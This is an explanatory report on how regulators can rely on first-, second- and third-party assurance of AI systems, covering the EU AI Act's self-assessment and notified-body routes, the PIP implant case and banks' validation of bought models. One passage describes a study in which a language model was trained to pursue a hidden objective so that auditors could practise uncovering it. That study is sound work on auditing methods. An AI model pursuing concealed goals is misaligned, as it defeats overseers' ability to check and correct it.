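# How regulators can use first-party, second-party and third-party assurance to check AI systems

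## What AI assurance is and what a regulator can use it for

AI assurance is the practice of checking an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements and communicating the outcome. Customers, investors and insurers can use these reports. Regulators can too, because they have to find out whether companies follow the rules and cannot check everything themselves.

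Assurance differs from opinion because it relies on stated criteria. As the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For example, an assessor can measure whether a hiring program shortlists women and men at similar rates, within a limit that the rules set. Another person can then repeat the measurement and dispute the result. An assessor who only looks over the program and calls it fair has given an opinion.

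Whoever writes the criteria therefore has much influence over the result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing a safety standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Criteria also need to be precise if a regulator wants a yes or a no. The UK government's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance, which confirms that a system meets a standard, from risk assurance, which examines open-ended questions about how a system works. A regulator that wants a yes or a no needs compliance assurance, but a rule that training data must be "sufficiently representative" leaves the result to someone's judgement.

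### Who does the checking

The usual vocabulary for assurance comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000 of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product (such as a program that ranks job applicants), process or organisation meets specified requirements. The standard classifies assessments by the checker's relationship to what is being checked.

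First-party assurance is carried out by the company that makes the program, or by a consultant acting for that company and under its control. Second-party assurance is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the program, such as an employer that tests it on last year's applicants before buying it. Third-party assurance is carried out by someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in the program as a user, such as an outside laboratory.

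These definitions do not mention money. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a laboratory can be independent even if the maker chooses it, pays it and can switch to another laboratory next year. ISO/IEC uses a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A regulator has to care about both, and people who argue over the independence of AI auditors usually mean both. They are arguing about how free the auditor is from the money, staff and influence of the auditee (the company whose system or practices are being checked), and from the auditee's power to choose its auditor.

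Some real arrangements, such as a rival developer testing a model, fit the scheme badly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. OpenAI used Anthropic's Claude models through a public API, the interface available to outside programmers, and both companies relaxed some of their safeguards so that the tests could run (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company controls the other and neither was testing as a customer, so this was technically third-party assurance. But it was hardly impartial, because a competitor gains if the other's model looks bad and, when the testing is mutual, may also gain by being lenient.

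One set of tests also had a technical limitation, because OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had devised to trip up OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, which OpenAI partly expected for that reason, and the tests could have missed a weakness specific to Claude. OpenAI itself warned against sweeping claims from the results. The idea has persisted, though, and the two companies' plans were in the news again in September 2026, in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

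Government institutes are also hard to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before their release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this as third-party assessment and credits it with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But ISO/IEC list regulators who enforce laws protecting consumers and the public among the organisations that represent users, which makes a regulator's own test a second-party one. An institute with no law to enforce fits better in the third-party group, at least unless it is testing models that its own government means to buy. The label probably matters less than the practical difference, which is that a company cannot take its business away from a government institute, though it may well be able to decide how much the institute sees.

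### Tests, inspections, audits and certificates

People use the names of these checks loosely, so a regulator that receives a "certificate" or an "audit" needs to know what the assessor actually did. The definitions below come from ISO/IEC, and the hiring program illustrates them.

Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. The laboratory might feed the program thousands of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and record how the scores change. The result of a test can be a number without a pass or fail verdict.

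Inspection means examining something and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. If a rule requires a person to review the program's rejections, for example, an inspector might visit the employer to check whether someone does.

In an audit, an auditor gathers information and objectively evaluates how far a system or process meets requirements that must be settled before the audit begins. An audit can cover a whole process or management system. For example, an auditor might read the maker's records to work out whether its engineers recheck the program after each update. The word "audit" is also commonly used more broadly, as in the UK government's guidance, where a "bias audit" looks at a system's inputs and outputs. In ISO/IEC's terms, that is largely testing.

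Certification is a statement by a third party that the requirements have been met. When the maker issues the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. A certificate covers a stated scope, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. The body repeats its checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, a practice ISO/IEC call surveillance.

In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that an assessor, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. It has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS vouches for the certifier and the certifier vouches for the maker's management system, so everyone involved can do their job properly without anybody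 having measured whether the hiring program marks down women.

### Why a regulator relies on other people's checks

The most obvious reason for a regulator to use AI assurance is a shortage of qualified staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because the alternative is to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), even specialist assurance firms have trouble finding employees who know enough about machine learning, law and standards. Regulators have to recruit from the same pool.

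A second reason is that a regulator may lack access. Without a legal power to demand more, it sees only what the public sees, which can be little. A developer may use its most dangerous model only inside the company or give it only to selected customers, and then nobody can learn about that model by testing the public product. A power to demand documents helps, but the regulator, unlike the developer's own engineers, may not know which ones to ask for.

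AI systems are also numerous and change quickly. A hiring program may get a new underlying model, a new scoring rule and new customers within a few months. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. If an authority visited each maker only every few years, its findings would mostly describe versions no longer in use.

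A regulator that relies on others still faces these difficulties, and some of them pass to the assessor. Assurance firms told the UK government that they too lack access to information about the systems they check. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of advanced models still rely on public information and public products. Where a developer does give assessors more access, it can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Assessment methods are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) presents outside assessment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest, but also describes how hard it still is to build an evaluation that measures what the assessor intends. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts about the science, and about the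 evaluators' independence, as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with them.

In first-party checks, by contrast, the maker has full access but a strong reason to be satisfied early. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off before they are ready, so that a release is not delayed. They add groupthink as a less sinister cause, since colleagues who have built something together may find it hard to voice doubts about it. So the regulator often has to choose between a checker with enough access to find faults and one that would report them.

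### Four uses

A regulator can make assurance a condition of market entry, so that a product cannot be sold until somebody has checked it. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields from education to law enforcement, would assess their own products. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices would go to an outside assessor designated by a member state, which EU law calls a "notified body". Such checks happen before a product can harm anyone on the market, but a product that passes by mistake goes on sale with official approval.

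A regulator can also require a periodic report, typically once a year. This suits systems that change, and it lets the regulator compare results across companies and years. The regulator learns nothing new between reports unless the rules also require a new check after a major update or an accident.

A more modest use of assurance reports is to decide where to inspect. The regulator sends its few inspectors to makers whose results are poor, missing or suspiciously clean. Mistakes do less harm here, because the inspectors check for themselves before the regulator fines anyone. But a maker that always passes may never get a visit, so the regulator also needs to inspect some companies at random.

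Finally, assurance produces records that a regulator can use as evidence in an investigation. If rejected applicants complain about the hiring program, the regulator can demand the old test reports and find out what the maker knew, and when. A certificate does not settle the matter in the maker's favour, since ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee by itself. Using test records in enforcement cases may give companies some reason to run fewer internal tests or to write less down.

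### What a pass is worth

In all four uses, the regulator has to decide how much to trust a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hiring programs are on the market, 30 of them break the rules, and no check ever fails a program that complies.

The makers check their own programs and catch 6 of the 30 breaches, so 24 of the 94 programs that pass are in breach. If outside laboratories do the checking instead, they catch 21 of the 30, and 9 of the 79 programs that pass are in breach.

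| Who checks | Breaches caught | Programs that pass | In breach among those that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 (all on sale) | 30 | 30% |
| The makers | 6 | 94 | 24 | 26% |
| Outside laboratories | 21 | 79 | 9 | 11% |

Passing either check lowers the chance that a program is in breach, but passing the self-check lowers it only slightly. An inspector who picked ten programs at random from the whole market would expect to find three in breach. Among ten that had passed a self-check, she would expect to find between two and three. The outside audit lowers the risk much more, but about one in nine programs that pass it is still in breach. To get that share below 5%, the laboratories would have to catch 27 of the 30 programs in breach.

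If *b* is the share of all programs that break the rules, and *d* is the detection rate (the share of those breaches that the check both finds and reports), then the share of passing programs that break the rules is *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*). For the outside audits, this is 0.3 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.21), or 0.09 / 0.79, which gives the 11%.

The regulator sees that 21 programs failed and 79 passed, but it doesn't see *b* or *d*. Those figures fit a market with 21 offenders and auditors who catch them all, the example above with 30 offenders and a detection rate of 70%, and a market with 42 offenders and auditors who catch half. In the first market, none of the passing programs is in breach, while in the last, 21 of the 79 are, or 27%. A high pass rate might mean that companies behave well or that the checks are weak, so the regulator has to learn the detection rate some other way.

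One way is to re-inspect a sample of the passing programs more thoroughly. If inspectors check 20 of the 79 thoroughly enough to miss nothing, they should find about two in breach. Scaled up, that suggests about eight missed breaches in all and a detection rate a little above 70%. But because the sample is small, about one time in sixteen it would contain no programs in breach, and the auditors would appear to have missed nothing. A back-check is a similar method in which someone else repeats part of an audit to test whether the auditor reported truthfully.

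A regulator can also test assessors by planting faults and seeing who finds them. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Anthropic did this to practise and improve auditing methods. A regulator could similarly give assessors a set of hiring programs with known defects and count how many defects they report. The result would apply only to the kinds of defect planted, and assessors may try harder when they suspect a test.

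The assumption that no compliant program fails also makes the checks look more accurate than they are. If the laboratories wrongly failed one in ten of the 70 compliant programs, 28 programs would fail, and 7 of those would be compliant. Those errors are tolerable if failure only prompts an inspection, but if failure barred a program from the market, they would keep seven lawful products out.

### Four questions to put to each scheme

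Regulators seldom have a measured detection rate for AI checks. They can, however, ask about the arrangements that push it up or down.

The first concerns independence, meaning who chooses the checker, who pays it and who can drop it. In an example from the UK government's guidance, a company builds an AI system to sift job candidates and brings in a third-party auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, examines data and systems, and finds that the system favours candidates from a certain area, which could disadvantage people by ethnicity, age or disability. It then helps the developers fix the problem. This help is useful, but if the same auditor returns the next year, it will be judging its own fixes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and to observe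 a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry.

Coverage is the range of systems, risks, parts of the company and periods of time that a check includes. If a laboratory tested only last spring's version of a hiring program, in English, for bias by sex, a regulator can't use the result to judge this autumn's version or how the program treats applicants with disabilities. For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose extending coverage to the whole organisation, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally.

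Access is what the checker may see or use, ranging from the public product to the model's inner workings, company records and interviews with staff. Companies sometimes have legitimate reasons to limit it. The UK government mentions commercial confidentiality, as well as firms that do not know what an assessor needs and fear that sharing too much would compromise their security. With less access, the checker must take more on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues grade audits into levels of assurance largely on that basis.

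The last question is what reaches the regulator. It might be the full report, a summary, a bare certificate or nothing unless the regulator asks. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and executives and, in some cases, for regulators, with shortened or redacted versions for everyone else. Withholding results can undo the benefit of good answers to the other three questions. If the laboratories in the example find 21 breaches but the makers choose which reports to send on, and they send only 6 of those reports, the regulator again sees 94 apparent passes with 24 offenders among them, as it did with the self-checks.

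## The EU's high-risk AI rules: self-assessment and notified bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, any "high-risk" AI system must pass a check before it can be sold in Europe. For most of these systems, the company that makes the system does the check itself. Lawmakers kept this arrangement from the Commission's 2021 draft. In July 2026 they postponed the checks, six days before the first were due to become compulsory.

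### Which systems are high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. For example, AI that guides a surgical robot is high-risk if it is a safety component of the robot and EU device law requires an outside assessment of the robot. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, policing and elections. One listed use is software that employers use "to analyse and filter job applications".

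Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Even if a system's use is on the high-risk list, the provider can decide that the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things like their reliability or performance at work. Most programs that rank job applicants probably do that. The European Commission also rules out the exemption for a system that recommends jobseekers to employers, because its recommendations directly affect who gets referred.

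A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Under the original Act, the entry would have included a short summary of the reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the summary, so an authority now has to request the provider's written assessment to find out why it thinks the exemption applies. Providers have also had little official help with these decisions. The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May.

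### Who does the check

A high-risk system has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who checks this:

| System | Route | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
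| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometric system whose provider has not, or for which no standards exist | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | The procedure in that product's own law | Depends on that law |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements it covers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. This presumption makes the standards valuable to companies. A good standard could also turn a phrase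 such as "sufficiently representative" into something an engineer can measure. If the standards organisations fail to deliver a standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect.

### A hiring program through internal control

A company that wants to start selling its hiring program to employers in the EU in 2028 first needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its products. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen things these procedures must cover, including how often the company runs its tests, how it collects and labels data, and which managers are responsible for what. A small company can do this on a smaller scale.

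Next the company writes the technical documentation, a file that describes the program's purpose and design, the data behind it, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. To test whether the program marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the engineers may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids them to process. The AI Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. The Omnibus extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, so an employer can now run its own bias test, which would be second-party assurance, but is not required to.

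*Annex VI* describes the assessment in three short instructions. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the program meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The annex sets no minimum amount of testing, and it allows the people who built the program to check it. If most of the training data are German CVs and the provider also wants to sell in Portugal, its own staff decide whether the data are representative enough, and they do not have to send their answer to anyone.

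If the system passes the assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Article 47* page, the declaration must identify the system, and the company must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The company then adds the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. An importer must verify that the assessment took place and the documentation exists, and a distributor must check for the mark, the declaration and the instructions, but neither has to run the system.

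After the sale, the provider must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if the program keeps learning from new applications, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Companies therefore do not have to repeat the assessment for each of these changes, but the first assessment then covers behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

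### A biometric system through a notified body

The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives face recognition for media archives as an example of a high-risk system. Such software searches footage for public figures by comparing faces with reference pictures. (Annex III leaves out software that only confirms that someone is who she claims to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.)

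A provider can avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. If it has applied only part of a standard, or if there is neither a standard nor a common specification, it must use a notified body. This gives providers a good reason to follow the standards. But a provider that assesses itself also judges whether it has followed them, so it may not notice if it has misread one.

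If the provider goes to a notified body, the assessor starts with the quality management system and then reviews the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider, and must run suitable tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This limit may not matter much for a face matcher, because an assessor can learn a lot by testing it on pictures, but it would matter more for a system whose worst faults appear rarely.

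If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically, gives the provider a report of each audit, and can visit the places where the company designs and tests its systems. It tells the national authority that supervises notified bodies which certificates it has granted, refused or withdrawn.

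The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot get two assessments and use the more favourable one. It can still choose a body that it expects to be lenient. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

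The Omnibus also stops some large companies from choosing their own notified body. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model (a model that can perform many different tasks), as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

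### What the authorities can demand

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that police products already on sale. For ten years after a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider must keep the technical documentation and the records of its quality management system available to them. An authority can obtain these documents by making a reasoned request, and can also ask for the system's automatically generated logs if the provider controls them.

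According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, an authority also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data as far as its task requires. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and testing or auditing based on the provider's data and documents has proved insufficient. The article does not mention a model's trained parameters, which determine most of what a learned system does. However, the EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities demand access to embedded software. Under the same law, inspectors can arrive unannounced, or buy a product under a false name and take it apart.

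If an authority finds that the hiring program discriminates, it can order the provider to correct the program, withdraw it from sale or recall it from employers. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. An equality body that enforces anti-discrimination law can get the documents as well. Since the Omnibus, it has to request them from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the provider if necessary.

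Authorities receive little of this unless they ask. They can look up the database entry, and the provider must report serious incidents and warn them if it learns that its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider keeps the test results, data sets, logs and procedures. If it discovers that its system breaks the rules, it must correct the system immediately and inform its distributors, but Article 20 requires it to tell an authority only if the system poses such a risk.

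Failed self-assessments don't appear in the database either. If a system fails, the company fixes it and tries again or abandons it, and only systems that pass are registered as compliant. The pass rate in the database will therefore always be 100%, but an authority can still pick systems from it at random for inspection.

### Waiting for standards and assessors

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July. For the uses in Annex III, including hiring and biometrics, the requirements and the checks now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

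Systems already on sale by then have much longer to comply. If a company sells one copy of its hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a program that only private employers use has no final deadline. Companies therefore have some reason to launch early and to call later updates minor.

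The Omnibus attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements. One standard had reached public consultation in October 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes this draft, prEN 18286, which turns Article 17 into controls that a company can carry out and an auditor can check. A company that follows the draft gains no presumption of conformity until the standards organisations adopt it and the Official Journal cites it. The draft deals with quality management, so it would not settle how accurate a face matcher has to be.

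The designation of notified bodies is no further along. Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, estimated before the Omnibus was final that designation for AI might begin in early 2027. If that is right, none of its members will have an AI designation by the end of 2026. Team-NB complained that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

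As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products check the AI in those products, as long as an earlier assessment has covered the bodies' independence and expertise. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, the stopgap lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for those products begin. Each designation will cover only specified kinds of AI, with separate codes for remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and for technologies from expert systems to AI agents. The total number of notified bodies will therefore be higher than the number that can assess any particular system.

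Without the delay, providers of new biometric systems could have been unable to get their systems assessed from August 2026. They would have needed a notified body because there were no standards to apply, and member states were late in setting up the arrangements for designating these bodies.

### What certification missed at PIP

Notified bodies have checked other products in Europe for decades, and their best-known failure concerns breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose implants went to some 300,000 women worldwide. Its approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. EU law required a notified body to assess such implants, and PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

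TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality management system and its design documents. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. The repeat visits added little because PIP could prepare for each one. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The French medical-device regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants.

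A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice later that year. However, in 2020 the same German court accepted that patients can in principle sue a notified body that neglects its duties, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

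By then the EU had tightened its rules. The Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory. A notified body now has to audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also carry out an unannounced audit and test a sample of devices as part of it. The same lead auditor generally cannot audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

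Annex VII of the AI Act contains only part of this. It requires periodic audits but does not state how often, and it does not mention unannounced visits. The notified body may run further tests on a system it has certified, but does not have to. A company could therefore show the notified body one version of its face-recognition software and sell another. The notified body could often catch this by comparing a customer's copy with the certified version, which would be much cheaper than cutting open implants. AI in medical devices is better covered, because the stricter device rules apply to it as well.

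PIP's own staff knew about the gel all along, so the case does not support self-assessment. A visit from the regulator ended the fraud.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

The Commission chose self-assessment partly to keep costs down. In its 2021 proposal, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. These sums are modest for most companies, and the shortage of assessors is a more serious objection to requiring third-party assessment. The Commission pointed out that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. If every hiring program had needed a notified body from the start, providers would have waited years for an assessment, or member states would have had to designate assessors who were not ready.

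Defenders of self-assessment can also argue that the provider's engineers know which data they left out, while an outside assessor depends heavily on documents those engineers wrote. But, as with other first-party checks, the provider also has a reason to decide too early that its system meets the requirements.

Self-assessment therefore depends on somebody checking afterwards, and authorities with few inspectors tend to wait for complaints. Surgeons could see that PIP's implants were rupturing, but a rejected job applicant may not know that a program scored her, and she can't see how it scored everyone else. If few people complain, an authority may fail to investigate a discriminatory hiring program for years, even though it has all the powers it needs to do so.

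The shortage of assessors may ease with time. Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission move hiring programs and the other self-assessed uses in Annex III to the notified-body route without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The best evidence on internal control would come from authorities inspecting a random sample of self-assessed systems, but no company has to self-assess before December 2027.

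## Banks' checks on the AI models they buy

Bank supervisors generally expect a bank to check any model it relies on, even if another company built it. They then examine the bank's work. A bank's check of a supplier's model is second-party assurance, because the bank is the supplier's customer. Banks had been doing these checks for years before they began to buy generative AI.

The main American text on the subject dates from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk" known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under SR 11-7, a bank that bought a model was expected to ask the supplier how it had designed and tested the model and where the model might fail. The bank was then expected to validate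 its own use of the model and plan for the supplier no longer offering it.

### Which guidance covers generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is shorter and softer, and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if bad management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

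The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". So the guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads customers' letters. The agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about AI. In July, a consultancy's note, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described this request as planned.

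American banks have mostly managed AI under two frameworks, one for model risk and one for outside suppliers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. The second, which the agencies issued in 2023, covers suppliers of any kind. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) added a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new expectations, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*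 (2026), so they will probably assess themselves anyway.

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, does not exclude generative AI. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with a qualitative output, such as the category of a complaint, whereas the American definition is limited to "quantitative estimates". Under SS1/23, a bank should satisfy itself that a supplier's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own models. A bank probably cannot do that for a large language model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

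### What the bank does with a bought model

Validation begins with the supplier's evidence about the model's purpose, the data used to develop it, its test results and where it performed badly. The Federal Reserve wants the bank's reviewers to have enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. It also accepts that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, in which case the reviewers have to rely more on their own tests.

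Next the bank tests the model on its own data, because a supplier's good results with American credit-card holders may not hold for Scottish mortgage borrowers. The bank normally does this before it first uses the model. If the business need is urgent, it may start using the model before the tests are finished, with tighter limits or closer monitoring until they are.

Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with what happened. The Federal Reserve calls this outcomes analysis. Suppose a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, and 50 of them default instead of the expected 30. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The bank has to work out whether the model is wrong or a recession has hit all the borrowers at once, and it may have to adjust or replace the model.

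The bank also monitors for changes in its customers, its products and the model itself. It keeps a file on this work, with an inventory of its models, the test results, the known limitations and the exceptions that managers have approved.

### A model that sorts complaints

Suppose a bank receives 20,000 complaints a month and buys access to a general-purpose model to sort them. The model sends serious complaints, such as allegations of discrimination, to specialists who reply within a day, while the other complaints wait two weeks.

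To test the model, the bank runs 2,000 old complaints through it, all of which staff have already sorted. The model agrees with the staff on 95% of them, which looks good. But only 20 of the 2,000 allege discrimination, and the model misses 2 of those. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%. So the bank digs 200 discrimination complaints out of its archive. The model misses 20, which narrows the range to between about 6% and 15%. (Both ranges assume that the staff sorted the old complaints correctly.)

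The bank should test the model on complaints from its own customers. The supplier may have trained the model on the many complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published online, so a good score on those could partly reflect memorization.

After launch, the complaints the model misses are harder to find. If 1% of complaints allege discrimination and the model misses a tenth of them, 20 a month are filed with nearly 20,000 ordinary complaints. A random sample of 500 from that group would more likely than not include none of the 20. The bank would do better to search the group for words that suggest discrimination, or to trace complaints that customers later took to a regulator or a court.

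The supplier can also change the model. If it lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while, the bank can rerun the same test complaints on the new version before switching. But a safety filter added without notice might make the model refuse to process complaints that describe threats or abuse, which are among those the bank most needs to see quickly.

| Matter | What the bank can test | What only the supplier knows | What an examiner might ask for |
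|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Misses by type of complaint and by language | The training data and failures in the supplier's own tests | Test results, error limits and who approved them |
| Fairness | Whether complaints in poor English get lower priority | Whether other customers have reported bias | Comparisons between groups, and what the bank did about any gap |
| Changes | The same complaints on the old and new versions | What changed, and what it plans to change next | A log of versions and retests |
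| Customers' data | What the bank sends, and whether it could remove names first | Who can read the data, and any breach not yet disclosed | The contract and the supplier's security reports |
| Failure | Whether staff can sort complaints by hand | How close its service has come to failing | The fallback plan and the record of a drill |

Examiners should decide how much of this to ask for based on what the model is allowed to do. In the OCC's example, a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A complaints model that only puts letters in order needs less control than one that also closes cases. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists things a bank may write down before launch, including what the system is not designed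 to do, which data it can reach and when a person has to review its output.

### What the examiner sees

Examiners now raise these subjects routinely. In the summer of 2026, Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" (ways to shut a system off). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that these agencies' umbrella group had published a guide for examiners, with questions, documents and risk tiers.

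Examiners usually work from the bank's file and interviews with its staff, without testing the model or visiting the supplier. They also rely on other people's checks. The OCC's 2017 *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* told examiners to consider the work of the bank's auditors and risk staff when deciding how much to examine. The Federal Reserve expects internal auditors to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous, and they generally do not repeat the validation.

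The bank's validators may therefore be the only people who test the model on the bank's complaints. If they picked easy complaints, the auditor and the examiner could both read the validation file without noticing. An examiner could guard against this by choosing 100 complaints herself and watching the bank run the model on them.

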